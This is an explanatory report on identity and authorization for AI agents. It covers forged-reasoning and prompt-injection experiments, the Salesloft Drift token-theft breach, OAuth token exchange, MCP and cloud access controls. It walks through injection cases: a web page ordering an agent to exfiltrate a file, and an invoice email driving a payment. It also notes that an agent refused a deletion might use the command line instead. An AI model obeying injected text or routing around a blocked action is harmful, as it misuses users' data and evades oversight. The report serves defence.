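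Forged arguments worked almost as often when they were absurd (60%) as when they were plausible (63%). But when the researchers kept the arguments and removed the style that resembled the model's own reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This is good evidence that the models complied because the text sounded like their own reasoning, since a persuasive argument should still have worked after the rewriting.

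The last experiment used ordinary prompt injection. An agent had to summarize a web page that contained a command to send out a private file. The researchers kept the command the same and varied the text around it with 212 templates, some of which stated that the command came from the user. In 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group where the probe rated the command least like a user's, and 70% of the time in the group where the probe rated it most like a user's.

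Those figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly the model's agreement to act indicates that a request came from its user. If the agent carries out 95% of its user's real requests, the likelihood ratio against the least convincing injections is 0.95 / 0.02, or about 48. Against the most convincing, it is 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.4. An attacker can choose the wording, so the lower figure is safer to plan for.

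The probes need access to a model's internal activity, so Ye and colleagues could use them only on open models, with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. The GPT-5 results fit their explanation, but they couldn't probe those models to confirm it. The templates may also have differed in other ways that affected the agent, although the link remained when the researchers compared templates that claimed the same role.

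### Whether newer models check identity better

These experiments, on models from late 2024 to early 2026, show some evidence of progress. The GPT-5 models resisted forged reasoning better than o4-mini did. In Isbarov and colleagues' GitHub tests, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 also resisted the instruction files that had misled earlier models.

A model can refuse an attack without identifying who sent it. Ye and colleagues distinguish between perceiving the true role of a text and remembering what attacks usually look like. A model that has seen many attempts to steal private files may refuse any request to send one, even from its owner. It would score well on a test made of familiar attacks but could still fail against a new attack.

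In their agent experiment, for example, all but one of the models obeyed a standard injection at most 2% of the time. Adding forged reasoning to the same command raised the rate to between 56% and 70% for every model. A company that tested only the standard attack would have thought most of these models were nearly safe.

A test could measure identity checking directly by using harmless requests that only some people are allowed to make. For example, Carol and Alice could each send a payroll agent the same request to change the date of a team meeting, which only Carol is allowed to do. A model that checks identity would act only for Carol, while one that instead looks for signs of an attack would probably act for both, because the request looks harmless. Testers should also include a case in which Alice's message claims to come from Carol, and one in which another agent reports that Carol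 has approved the change.

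## The Salesloft Drift breach and the management of non-human accounts

In August 2025, attackers used tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat product, to copy data from many of the companies that used it. They could do this without interacting with the chat agent. Even an agent that always recognizes its user can't protect a token that someone copies from the developer's servers.

Companies used Drift to chat with visitors to their websites. Many also connected it to Salesforce, where they kept records of customers, sales and support requests. Once an administrator approved the connection, Drift could use OAuth tokens to access those records without anyone logging in. These tokens are non-human identities, a term that covers any account, key, token or certificate that software uses to identify itself.

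### How the attackers reached the tokens

Drift's owner, Salesloft, hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. Mandiant's findings appear in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, a page of security notices. The attackers first got into Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows. They then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.

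| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The attackers have access to Salesloft's GitHub account |
| 8 to 18 August | They use Drift's tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 28 August | Google confirms that the attackers also stole tokens for Drift's email connection |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
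| 16 September | Drift returns, with some connections still switched off |

In early September, CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers entered either GitHub or AWS. Mandiant's final summary gives part of the answer. The attackers looked for secrets using personal access tokens, which give software a person's access to GitHub, and copied secrets from environment variables. The summary doesn't explain where they got the tokens.

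SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that Salesloft made the security of its AWS environment depend on GitHub by storing AWS deployment secrets there. Customers' Salesforce data depended in turn on AWS, because Salesloft kept the access tokens there. Most customers probably thought of Drift only as an approved app.

### Why Salesforce accepted the requests

The requests passed Salesforce's checks because the tokens were genuine and the customers had approved Drift. Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), attributes the attack to the stolen tokens, not to a flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

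Salesforce could tell which app a token belonged to, but it needed other evidence, such as the internet address a request came from, to tell whether that app was using the token. Salesloft told its partners that all real Drift traffic came from a known set of addresses. Of the 20 addresses that Larsen and colleagues linked to the attackers, 18 belonged to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. A valid Drift token sent from Tor was therefore very strong evidence of theft.

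The attackers exported records of customers, users, sales and support cases, then searched them for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. If a customer had once pasted a password into a support request, the attackers could have used it to get into another system. As with the token on PocketOS's disk, whoever held the first credential could eventually reach more than its permissions covered.

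### How many organisations were affected

Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted organizations". By early September, The Hacker News reported only 22 companies that had confirmed they were affected. *AI Security* (Kolhe, 2026), an article by an employee of the identity company Okta, restates Google's figure as over 700 organisations that the attackers infiltrated, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. However, 22 is surely too low a count of victims, since many companies would not have announced a breach or finished investigating one by then.

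### Cancelling the tokens

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, which cut off both the attackers and Drift itself. An access token gives an app access to data, usually for a short time, and a refresh token lets the app get a new access token when the old one expires.

Salesloft initially said the incident did not affect customers without a Salesforce connection. Google then found that on 9 August the attackers had used Drift Email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the product as compromised.

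The remaining work depended on how a customer had connected its software. For OAuth connections, Salesloft could replace the client keys it managed centrally, which invalidated all the affected tokens. For connections that used an API key, each customer had to revoke the key in the third-party service. If a customer missed the notice, the attackers could still have had a working key.

Salesloft's first notice also asked administrators to log in again and reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Mandiant dates the whole intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, so anyone who reconnected promptly may have put a new token into a system the attackers could still enter. Salesforce later disabled the connection as a precaution.

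### Which management practices would have helped

Kolhe blames the breach mainly on tokens that stayed valid for months after Salesforce and other services issued them. This criticism is fair for companies that had stopped using Drift. But a company that still used Drift needed a working token, and an attacker inside Drift's systems could have stolen a new token as easily as an old one.

An inventory lists every non-human identity, what it can access and where its credentials are kept. It would have helped customers after the breach, when they had to find everything they had connected to Drift. Some might also have seen from it beforehand how much they depended on Salesloft. It would not have stopped the theft, because the attackers used a token that would have been on the list.

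Each identity should also have a named human owner who can say whether the company still needs it. In the Drift breach, an owner would mainly have helped customers respond faster, especially those who had to revoke API keys themselves. When an owner leaves the company, the job has to pass to someone else.

Giving each agent its own account makes its activity easier to see and its access easier to cut off. Larsen and colleagues advise customers to review the activity of Drift's connection user in their Salesforce logs. That works well if only Drift used the account. If a reporting tool used it too, the company would have to separate the two sets of requests and might hesitate to disable the account. But a separate account doesn't block a thief, because the stolen token identifies the thief as Drift.

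Least privilege, which means granting only the access a task requires, could have greatly limited the damage. A chat product that books sales meetings probably doesn't need to read old support cases, where customers may have left passwords. The security company Sophos used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data (Sophos, 2025). A company that wanted Drift to answer questions about support cases could not have restricted it so tightly.

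Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a copy:

usable time = the earlier of expiry and revocation − time of theft

A thief who steals an access token that expires in an hour can use it for at most an hour, but one who also steals a refresh token may be able to keep getting new access tokens until someone revokes the refresh token. The Drift attackers took refresh tokens, and 12 days passed between the first known misuse and the revocation, so shorter-lived access tokens alone would probably have made little difference. Renewal has to require something the thief lacks, such as a key that never leaves the app's own hardware.

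Regularly replacing credentials, known as rotation, has a similar weakness, because new Drift tokens would have gone into the same AWS environment as the old ones. Rotating Salesloft's GitHub tokens during the spring might have interrupted the attack before it reached AWS, although the guest user gave the attackers another way in. Salesloft has since barred personal access tokens and outside collaborators from its GitHub account.

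Behavioural monitoring compares an account's activity with its normal behaviour. Here it could have shortened the breach considerably, because the Tor addresses and the bulk exports were unusual. The attackers deleted their query jobs, but this did not affect the logs. A customer could have gone further and refused any request that used Drift's token from an unknown address. Clari, which has since combined with Salesloft, now recommends such address limits for its own Salesforce connection. These limits would have stopped the Tor traffic, but attackers who had already entered Drift's AWS environment might have sent requests from there instead.

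Removal means revoking an identity's access once nobody needs it. Secureworks, a Sophos company, disabled Drift and all its connections in April 2025, four months before the data theft. Uninstalling an app doesn't always end its access. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports that OAuth permissions last until someone revokes them, often long after an employee has stopped using the tool.

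Only Salesloft could have protected the tokens at their source, but customers could probably have limited the damage most by narrowing the tokens' permissions and restricting where they could be used. An inventory and a named owner would mainly have helped customers respond faster.

### What the 43% figure measures

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a widely cited survey of how companies manage agents' accounts. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran it online in January 2026 and received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

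The survey found that 43% of organisations used shared or generic service accounts for agents. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, because the percentages add up to 174%. The 43% is therefore the share of organisations with at least some agents on shared accounts, not the share of agents using them. A count of organisations cannot support the report's heading that most agents "borrow" an identity.

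In November 2026, Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*, covered a much larger survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. It came from Postman, which sells tools for building and managing APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. The two surveys asked about overlapping practices in different words:

| What respondents reported | Share | Source |
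|---|---|---|
| Agents use a shared or generic service account | 43% | Baron |
| Agents have their own dedicated identity | 36% | Baron |
| Agents act under a human user's identity | 31% | Baron |
| A shared or generic account typically determines an agent's access | 11% | Baron |
| Agents log in with the same credentials as any other API client | About 30% | Pogorelec |
| Every agent has its own identity | About a third | Pogorelec |

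The drop from 43% to 11% within one survey shows how much a question's wording matters. The 11% comes from a question about how an agent's access is "typically" determined, to which respondents apparently gave a single answer, so shared accounts may be common without being the usual arrangement.

Postman also found that companies that design their APIs before the software around them were more likely to give agents their own identities. Yet 43.2% of these companies let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that never design APIs first. These API-first companies run more agents, so they have more chances to share a credential. Pogorelec notes that the survey shows only a correlation, and that this group included more executives, who may not know what their teams do every day.

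### Inventory, monitoring and removal in practice

Fewer than a quarter of the companies in Postman's survey keep a list of their agents, and only 9% have a process for retiring one. In Baron's survey, 33% of respondents didn't know how often their organisation rotated agents' credentials, and another 9% said it did so rarely or never.

Earlier Cloud Security Alliance surveys found similar gaps. In one commissioned by Strata Identity (2026), 21% of respondents kept a real-time inventory of active agents, and 44% used static API keys to authenticate them. Digital IT News' *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security Report Released* describes another, commissioned by Oasis Security, in which 78% lacked documented and formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities.

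Survey respondents sound much more confident when the question is broad. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) covers a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, of whom 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. *NHIs Now the Number One Corporate Entry Point for Hackers* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a wider gap from SpyCloud's survey of 750 security staff at organisations with at least 500 employees. In that survey, 95% thought they had adequate visibility into non-human identities, but 36% monitored them.

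SpyCloud also found that non-human identities accounted for 31% of intrusions, compared with 17% for social engineering. Non-human identities include service accounts, API keys and authentication tokens as well as AI agents, so the 31% doesn't show how many intrusions involved an agent.

Aembit, Strata and Oasis sell identity products, and SpyCloud sells protection against identity threats. Postman has a less direct interest in the results. A sponsor can influence results by choosing the questions and which answers to publicize, and people who worry about agents may be more willing to respond. The surveys' results are similar enough to suggest that many companies lack basic controls, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

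Data from companies' systems avoids some of these problems. Nudge Security, which monitors the apps that employees use, analysed anonymized customer records for a report that Markovic covers. Among organisations with any agents, the median had seven. Agents often worked through their creator's OAuth permission or API key, so the logs showed the employee and not the agent. Tokens that name both the employee and the agent would help to distinguish them. Nudge's customers may not be typical either, and "often" does not specify how many agents used their creator's access.

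### Why the ratios vary so much

Articles about non-human identities often open with the ratio of those identities to people. Aembit's *The Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) gives 50 to 1. Kolhe gives 144 to 1, in one place as a general fact and in another as the figure for "some enterprises".

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 10,000 service accounts, 90,000 API keys and tokens, and 600,000 certificates that it issued to short-lived programs over a year. Its ratio of non-human identities to employees is 2 to 1 if it counts only service accounts, 20 to 1 if it adds keys and tokens, and 140 to 1 if it also adds the certificates. Counting only the certificates valid on a particular day would lower the last figure. Results also depend on the companies studied, since businesses that run much of their software in the cloud usually have more of these identities.

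A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean more danger. If the company replaced a year-long token with a new one every day, it would issue 365 tokens instead of one, but a stolen token would be useful for a much shorter time. The number of valid credentials that nobody owns or needs would be a better measure, but a company can't count those without an inventory.

### OWASP and NIST guidance

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security flaws, published a list of the top ten risks for non-human identities in 2025. The first is improper offboarding, which means failing to remove an identity that is no longer needed. The Drift breach better fits the entries on leaked secrets, vulnerable third parties and long-lived secrets. Other entries cover excessive privileges and the use of one identity for several programs.

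The list also includes the risk of people using accounts meant for software, but it has no separate entry for agents using people's accounts, which 31% of organisations in Baron's survey reported. OWASP's later list for AI agents covers that problem under identity and privilege abuse. Kolhe credits OWASP with a finding that credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after they are no longer needed, but doesn't describe the sample, so the figure is hard to interpret.

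NIST has published more detailed advice on tokens than on agents. In September 2026, it finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, and are recommendations for government agencies and cloud providers.

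In their February 2026 draft, Booth and colleagues asked what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should last for one task or longer, and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. The draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference listing.

In August, NIST drew on those responses to argue that identity management has had many of these problems for decades. The Drift breach supports this view, since the same theft could have happened to a chat product without a language model. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October.

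NIST also plans a project to demonstrate how companies can identify and authorize agents. The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI". By November 2026, NIST had released a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources, but it was still gathering feedback to decide the project's scope and had not drafted a project description.

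## Tokens that name both the user and the agent

The credentials in most of the earlier incidents identified only one party. A shared service account identifies the payroll agent but not Alice, and a borrowed login identifies Carol but not the agent. A token can name both the user and the agent, so the database can use both to determine what to allow.

### Exchanging one token for another

In OAuth, the user logs in to an authorization server and approves a program's access. The server then issues a token to the program. The token lists scopes, which are short names for kinds of access, such as reading files. It usually also names an audience, the service that should accept it.

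That arrangement covers one program calling one service. If the service then has to call another on the user's behalf, it needs a second token. It can get one through token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define in *RFC 8693*. For the payroll agent, the exchange could go like this:

1. The agent sends the authorization server two tokens, one that represents Alice and one that represents the agent.
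2. It also names the service it wants to call and the scopes it wants.
3. The server checks both tokens against its policy and issues a new token for that service.

The main contents of the new token might be:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://payroll.example.com",
  "scope": "read_own_pay",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "payroll-agent" }
}
```

The "sub" field, short for subject, names the user whose authority the token carries. The "act" field, short for actor, names the agent using that authority. An impersonation token would have the same first three fields but no "act" field, so the database would treat the agent's request as Alice's own. The authorization server normally signs the token, which prevents the agent from changing the names.

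An agent that sends only Alice's token can't get a token that names both Alice and the agent, because the server has no proof of the agent's identity. Sending the agent's own token as well doesn't guarantee one, since the server's policy determines which kind it issues. A company that wants delegation should therefore inspect the tokens its server issues.

Two optional checks make the exchange safer. Alice's original token can include a "may_act" field that names the program allowed to act for her, and the server can refuse any other program. The server can also require a program to authenticate before exchanging a token. Jones and colleagues warn that without this requirement, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for more tokens.

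### What the two names allow

A service that receives both names can combine three limits:

permitted actions = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's scope

This is the Android rule with the task added. Suppose the payroll agent may read any pay record and the email of whoever it is working for:

| Request | User's rights | Agent's rights | Task's scope | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice asks for her own pay | Her record, her email | All records, the user's email | Her record | Her record |
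| Alice asks for Bob's pay | Her record, her email | All records, the user's email | Bob's record | Nothing |
| Carol asks for a summary of one email | All records, her email | All records, the user's email | That email | That email |

Naming both the user and the agent in the token is enough to protect Bob's record from Alice. It doesn't protect the record when Carol opens a hostile email, because both she and the agent have rights to all 5,000 records. In that case, only the task's scope keeps the agent from accessing them.

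The scope is also the hardest of the three to write. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as "files.read" doesn't specify which documents the task needs, who may receive them or that access should end when the task does. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can include these details, but someone still has to turn a request in ordinary English into a list of permissions. If a model does this, a manipulated prompt could lead it to request more access than the task needs.

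A careless request can also widen access. Suppose the agent needs to read payroll data and write to a calendar, and it requests a single token with the scopes "read" and "write" for both services. Under the token exchange rules, every scope applies at every service, so the token also covers writing to payroll and reading the calendar. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

### An invoice that requests a payment

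Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a valid credential reaches the last service although a document caused the request. It is a worked example, not an experiment. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and the attack proceeds in six steps:

| Step | What happens | Defence that could stop it here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user authorizes the inbox agent to summarize invoices | None, since the request is legitimate |
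| 2 | The agent reads a message that contains hostile text | None, since the task requires reading messages |
| 3 | The text asks for a payment | None, if the agent takes the text as an instruction |
| 4 | The inbox agent passes the request to a finance agent and leaves out the read-only limit | A check on the data's origin |
| 5 | A payment tool receives a valid credential and starts the payment | A narrowed scope |
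| 6 | The payment service recognizes the caller but not the message's influence | A token with both names, if the user may not make payments |

At step 4, software that tracks the source of text, as GitHub's integrity labels do, could detect that the payment request came from a message and refuse to pass it on. This is the earliest of the three defences, but it depends on correct labels.

At step 5, a narrowed scope would leave the finance agent with a token that only permits reading invoices, so the tool would reject the payment even if no one recognized the hostile text. This protection fails if the finance agent, or any other agent further down the chain, can use a wider credential instead, such as its own service account with permission to pay.

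At step 6, the result depends on who the user is. If Alice asked for the summary, the payment service would reject the payment because the token names her and she isn't allowed to pay invoices. If Carol asked and she is allowed to pay invoices, the service would accept both her name and the agent's, and the payment would go through. The log would at least record that an agent made the payment for her, which would help an investigator.

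A slightly different request would weaken the first two defences as well. If Carol asks the agents to pay the invoices that are due, the task's scope has to include payments, and the payee's account number has to come from a document. A forged invoice then looks much like a real one. The payment service could check the account number against the company's list of approved suppliers, or ask Carol to approve any payee that isn't on the list.

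### MCP's ban on passing tokens along

MCP applies part of this design to the connection between agents and tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced the fifth and current release of the specification on 28 July 2026 and noted that it hardens authorization.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires an agent's software to state which MCP server a token is for, and requires the server to reject tokens meant for anyone else. To call another service, the server must get a separate token from that service's authorization server and must not pass along the one it received.

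Suppose the payroll agent also connects to a stranger's weather server, and the company's services accept any genuine token from the company's authorization server. The weather server's operator could take the token the agent sent with its forecast request and use it to read Alice's pay. If the payroll database accepts only tokens with its own address in the audience field, it will reject the token meant for the weather server.

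The ban doesn't require the second token to name Alice. A payroll MCP server could accept Alice's token correctly, then call the database with a service account that may read every record. This would follow the rule, but the database couldn't identify who had made the request. South (2025), in the OpenID Foundation paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, observed that MCP had not fully standardized how a server authenticates to the services behind it, so developers often built their own methods. Token exchange could fill this gap by naming both Alice and the MCP server in the new token.

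Many servers may not reach that point, because the Model Context Protocol makes authorization optional. Its authorization rules also apply only to servers reached over HTTP. A server that runs on the user's machine and exchanges text directly with the agent's software should instead take its credentials from the environment.

Access can also grow during a session. When a server refuses a request because the token's scope is too narrow, the agent's software should ask for a new token with both the old scopes and the missing ones:

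new scopes = old scopes ∪ scopes needed now

This saves the user from approving the same access again. But if Alice asks about her pay and then changes her bank details, the agent still has permission to change them when she goes back to asking about pay. A separate token for each task would be safer but would require more approvals.

### Six gaps in MCP authorization

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, listed six weaknesses in MCP's authorization in April, three months before the current version. A token with both names helps with some of them:

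| Weakness | Example at the payroll company | Would a token with both names help? |
|---|---|---|
| No separate authentication for each tool | An agent that connects to look up pay can also call the tool that changes bank details | Only if the server also requires a different scope for each tool |
| Confused deputy | A routine lookup makes the server use its own access to all records | Yes, if the database checks Alice's rights |
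| Concentrated privileges | An attacker who takes over the server gets the access of all its tools | Somewhat, if the server holds only short-lived tokens for current users |
| Scattered logs | The payroll tool and the email tool each record part of one request | Somewhat, since both logs could include the same two names |
| Too many visible tools | Hostile text can exploit a tool the task never needed | No |
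| No link from a call to its approval | The log records a salary change but not the approval behind it | No, since Carol's name doesn't show what she approved |

The first weakness depends partly on how developers build their servers. Otsuka and colleagues write that an agent gains access to every tool once it has authenticated to a server. But MCP's authorization text lets a server require particular scopes for an operation, and those scopes can depend on the values in the request. Developers can therefore protect each tool separately, though a careless one can still accept the same token for everything.

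The last weakness could be the most important in a dispute. Suppose Carol approves a 2% raise for Bob and the agent enters 20%. The token correctly names Carol and the agent, and the salary change was within the token's scope. To show that the agent exceeded its instructions, the company needs a record of the approved figure that the agent could not have altered.

### A marker for calls through AWS's agent tools

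AWS has deployed a different way to distinguish agents from people. When an agent makes a request through one of the several MCP servers that AWS runs for its customers, the server uses the caller's own AWS credentials, so an engineer's agent starts with the engineer's permissions. The server also marks the request with two condition keys, which are facts about a request that an access policy can test. According to AWS, "aws:ViaAWSMCPService" is true whenever a request comes through such a server, and "aws:CalledViaAWSMCP" identifies the server.

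A company can use these keys to let an engineer delete files directly but not through the agent tools. The check has to happen at the file store, not at the tool. One of the AWS server's tools can carry out any AWS operation, so the company can infer almost nothing about what an agent will do from its permission to use that tool.

An agent can't forge the keys, because AWS adds them itself. But AWS acknowledges that coding agents can also call its services directly from a command line, and those requests don't carry the keys. A policy that forbids deletion only when the keys are present would then allow the agent to delete, just as it would allow the engineer.

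The marker is therefore good evidence that a request came through an AWS agent tool, but its absence is poor evidence that a person made the request. An agent may avoid the marker without meaning to. If the tool refuses a deletion, the agent may try the command line just to finish the job.

The company can fix this by giving the agent its own role, a set of AWS permissions separate from the engineer's. If that role can't delete files, the agent can't use it to delete them by any route. Alternatively, the company can reverse the test so that the agent's role works only when the marker is present and direct calls fail. Either way, the agent must not be able to reach the engineer's credentials, or it can still act as the engineer.

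MCP servers that customers run themselves don't get the automatic marker. Their developers can attach a similar tag when the server requests temporary credentials, but the tag is set by the server's own code, so it is only as reliable as that code. According to AWS's documentation, older rules that blocked its MCP server through the former "aws-mcp" permissions no longer have any effect. A company that relied on one of those rules has to rewrite it with the new keys, or the agents it meant to block can get through.

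AWS also supports the overlap rule through session policies, which temporarily narrow a role's permissions. An agent with a role that can read and write files could request read-only credentials before it uses a reporting tool. The agent gets only the permissions that both the role and the session policy allow, so the policy can never add access. This suits a company that writes its own agent. An engineer who uses a ready-made coding assistant normally can't add this step, so AWS recommends a narrow role and a fixed upper limit on its permissions.

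### Managed identities on Microsoft's Azure

Microsoft's Azure cloud offers managed identities for software. According to Surapani and colleagues, an agent can use one to authenticate as itself and get access based on an assigned role.

However, Surapani and colleagues note that with such cloud controls, the service behind the agent receives the agent's identity but not what the human user authorized the agent to do. The company needs to pass on the user's identity too, as with an ordinary service account.

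AWS's marker shows the route a request took and leaves the engineer's name on the request, while Azure's managed identity shows which software is calling, but neither records the task.

### Existing standards or new ones

Otsuka and colleagues argue that identity systems for agents "must be designed from first principles". An agent has no body to anchor its identity, anyone can copy it, it can behave differently given the same input, and it has no legal standing of its own. They conclude that extending systems designed for humans will fail.

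South, more moderately, argues that existing OAuth standards work well inside one organization when an agent acts while its user is present, but may fall short when agents work across organizations, run unattended for a long time or serve several people at once. He also warns that if each vendor invents its own agent identity system, developers will have to build a separate connection to each, and each system will have its own vulnerabilities.

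Unpredictable behaviour is a weak reason to replace identity systems, since even Carol's password doesn't guarantee that she will enter the right salary. It is a better reason to limit an agent's access and check its actions. Copying is a more serious problem, but Otsuka and colleagues themselves describe existing certificates that distinguish running copies of a program, and report that Block, a payments company, uses them with OAuth in production.

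Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, make the more specific objection that a token's contents are fixed when the server issues it, but an agent may come up with an action nobody listed, and conditions may change while it works. Ibrahim and Li propose keeping delegations in a graph that the authorization system consults at each action. A rule might let an agent edit proposals but not budgets, or read Carol's email only while the agent is on the company network. This design reuses the company's existing access rules, so it adds to current systems more than it replaces them.

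For a payroll agent inside one company, current standards are probably enough if the company uses them. The case for new standards is much stronger when Alice's agent passes work to a bank's agent, which passes it to a third company. The bank may not recognize Alice's employer as an authority on her identity, and the bank and the employer may use the same scope name for different things.

Engineers have proposed standards for these situations at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. A draft known as AIMS combines existing identity certificates with OAuth. Each request would carry a fresh signature made with the agent's secret key, so a service could verify the original caller even after the request had passed through several others. As of April 2026, according to Otsuka and colleagues, the draft's security section still read "TODO Security".

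*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a smaller problem, which is that different kinds of token have no consistent way to represent the actor or indicate whether it is an agent. Two services may therefore both support an "act" field and still interpret it differently. Both drafts are individual proposals, not agreed standards, and the April version of McGuinness's expired on 1 November.

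### Long chains of agents

Token exchange can record more than one agent by placing one "act" field inside another. If Carol's inbox agent passes work to a finance agent, the new token names Carol as the subject, the finance agent as the current actor and the inbox agent as an earlier one.

But Jones and colleagues call earlier actors "informational only" and forbid a service from using them to decide access. If an agent that reads outside email appears earlier in the chain, a payment service that follows the standard can't refuse the payment for that reason, although doing so would be a sensible precaution in the invoice example.

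*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a critique sent to the IETF's OAuth mailing list in February 2026, gives a good reason for the restriction. The steps in the chain carry no separate signatures, so a compromised agent might be able to combine tokens from different tasks into a history that never happened.

The authorization server can limit the danger by narrowing access at every exchange:

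scope at step n + 1 ⊆ scope at step n

If the inbox agent may only read invoices, the finance agent can't get permission to pay them. Otsuka and colleagues note that services lack a shared vocabulary for comparing scopes, so a server may be unable to determine whether one company's "invoice.process" is narrower than another's "finance.write". Within one company, administrators can settle this by defining the scopes themselves.

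Some tokens, such as macaroons, let an agent narrow their permissions before passing them on, for example by setting a time limit or allowing only one recipient. The last service to receive the token still has to understand each restriction to enforce it.

### Revoking access during a task

A user may withdraw permission while agents are still working. Under the token exchange standard, revoking the original token doesn't automatically revoke tokens that an agent got in exchange for it. A company can set up its system to revoke them together, but the standard doesn't require it.

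Suppose that exchanged tokens last an hour and nobody has built the link:

- **10:00** The inbox agent exchanges Carol's token for one of its own.
- **10:05** Carol revokes her permission.
- **10:59** The inbox agent exchanges its token, which is still valid, for one that the finance agent can use.
- **11:59** The finance agent's token expires.

Carol's agents keep working for almost two hours after she tells them to stop, and further exchanges could extend that time. With one-minute tokens, like the one in Jones and colleagues' example, the same two exchanges would let them continue for less than two minutes. The agents would have to return to the authorization server much more often, and the server could refuse them each time.

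A token's expiry isn't tied to the task either, so the token can remain valid after the agent has finished or expire halfway through. A call that was fine as the first step may be wrong as the fiftieth, so Surapani and colleagues suggest considering the state of the task and how many times the agent has used its permission.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes further complications. An agent may continue a subtask after the agent that assigned it has changed the plan. A message may remain in a queue after someone has withdrawn approval to send it. An agent may also repeat an operation if the service doesn't confirm that it succeeded. Revoking access and retrying can therefore leave a company unsure whether it made a payment once, twice or not at all.

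When users share an agent, it is unclear how much access it should lose if one of them revokes authorization. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that removes one link from a graph of delegations but keeps an agent's access as long as another valid path leads to the agent. If both Carol and the finance director authorized a reporting agent, it can keep working for the director after Carol withdraws her authorization. It should still stop Carol's jobs, so the company has to know which user each job belongs to.

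### Asking for approval too often

Checking with the user before each action avoids some of these problems but creates another. If an agent asks Carol to approve 300 actions a day and she spends ten seconds on each, she loses 50 minutes a day and will probably start approving them without reading. South expects users to face thousands of requests as agents multiply, and notes that approving broad access in advance conflicts with giving agents only the access they need.

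A method called CIBA lets an agent request approval from a user who has left the conversation. The agent contacts the identity provider, the service that handles logins, which sends a prompt to the user's phone and issues a token if the user agrees. Because the approval happens outside the agent, the agent can't approve its own request. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that CIBA can keep up with the number of requests that agents make.

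Surapani and colleagues recommend matching the check to the risk. An agent could read low-risk data with a narrow token, the service could check both identities for riskier operations, and a person would approve payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The approval prompt should include the exact action, its target and the sources that influenced it. In the invoice example, Carol would have a reason to refuse if the prompt showed that the payment request came from an unknown sender's email, but not if it only requested permission for the finance agent to continue.

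### Agents with no single user

Some agents run without a user. A payroll agent, for example, might look for duplicate payments every night. Jones and colleagues note that a program acting on its own behalf involves neither delegation nor impersonation. The overlap is then only between the agent's rights and the task's scope, so the company has to set both more carefully.

Ibrahim and Li would rule out this arrangement because they require every agent to work under a user's delegation. South accepts that some agents will act independently and need their own credentials, permissions and logs. Naming Carol as the user for the nightly check would meet Ibrahim and Li's requirement, but it would also give the agent her rights and record her as the source of actions she never requested. It seems better to name the agent as the subject and list Carol separately as the person responsible for it.

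An agent in a group chat has several users. If Carol asks it for Bob's salary in a channel that Alice can read, Carol is allowed to see the salary, but the reply would also reveal it to Alice. The agent's software could limit each reply to what everyone in the channel may see, or send the answer to Carol privately. South found no widely used protocol for agents that serve a group whose members have different permissions. A token with one "sub" field also has no obvious place for the other users' names.
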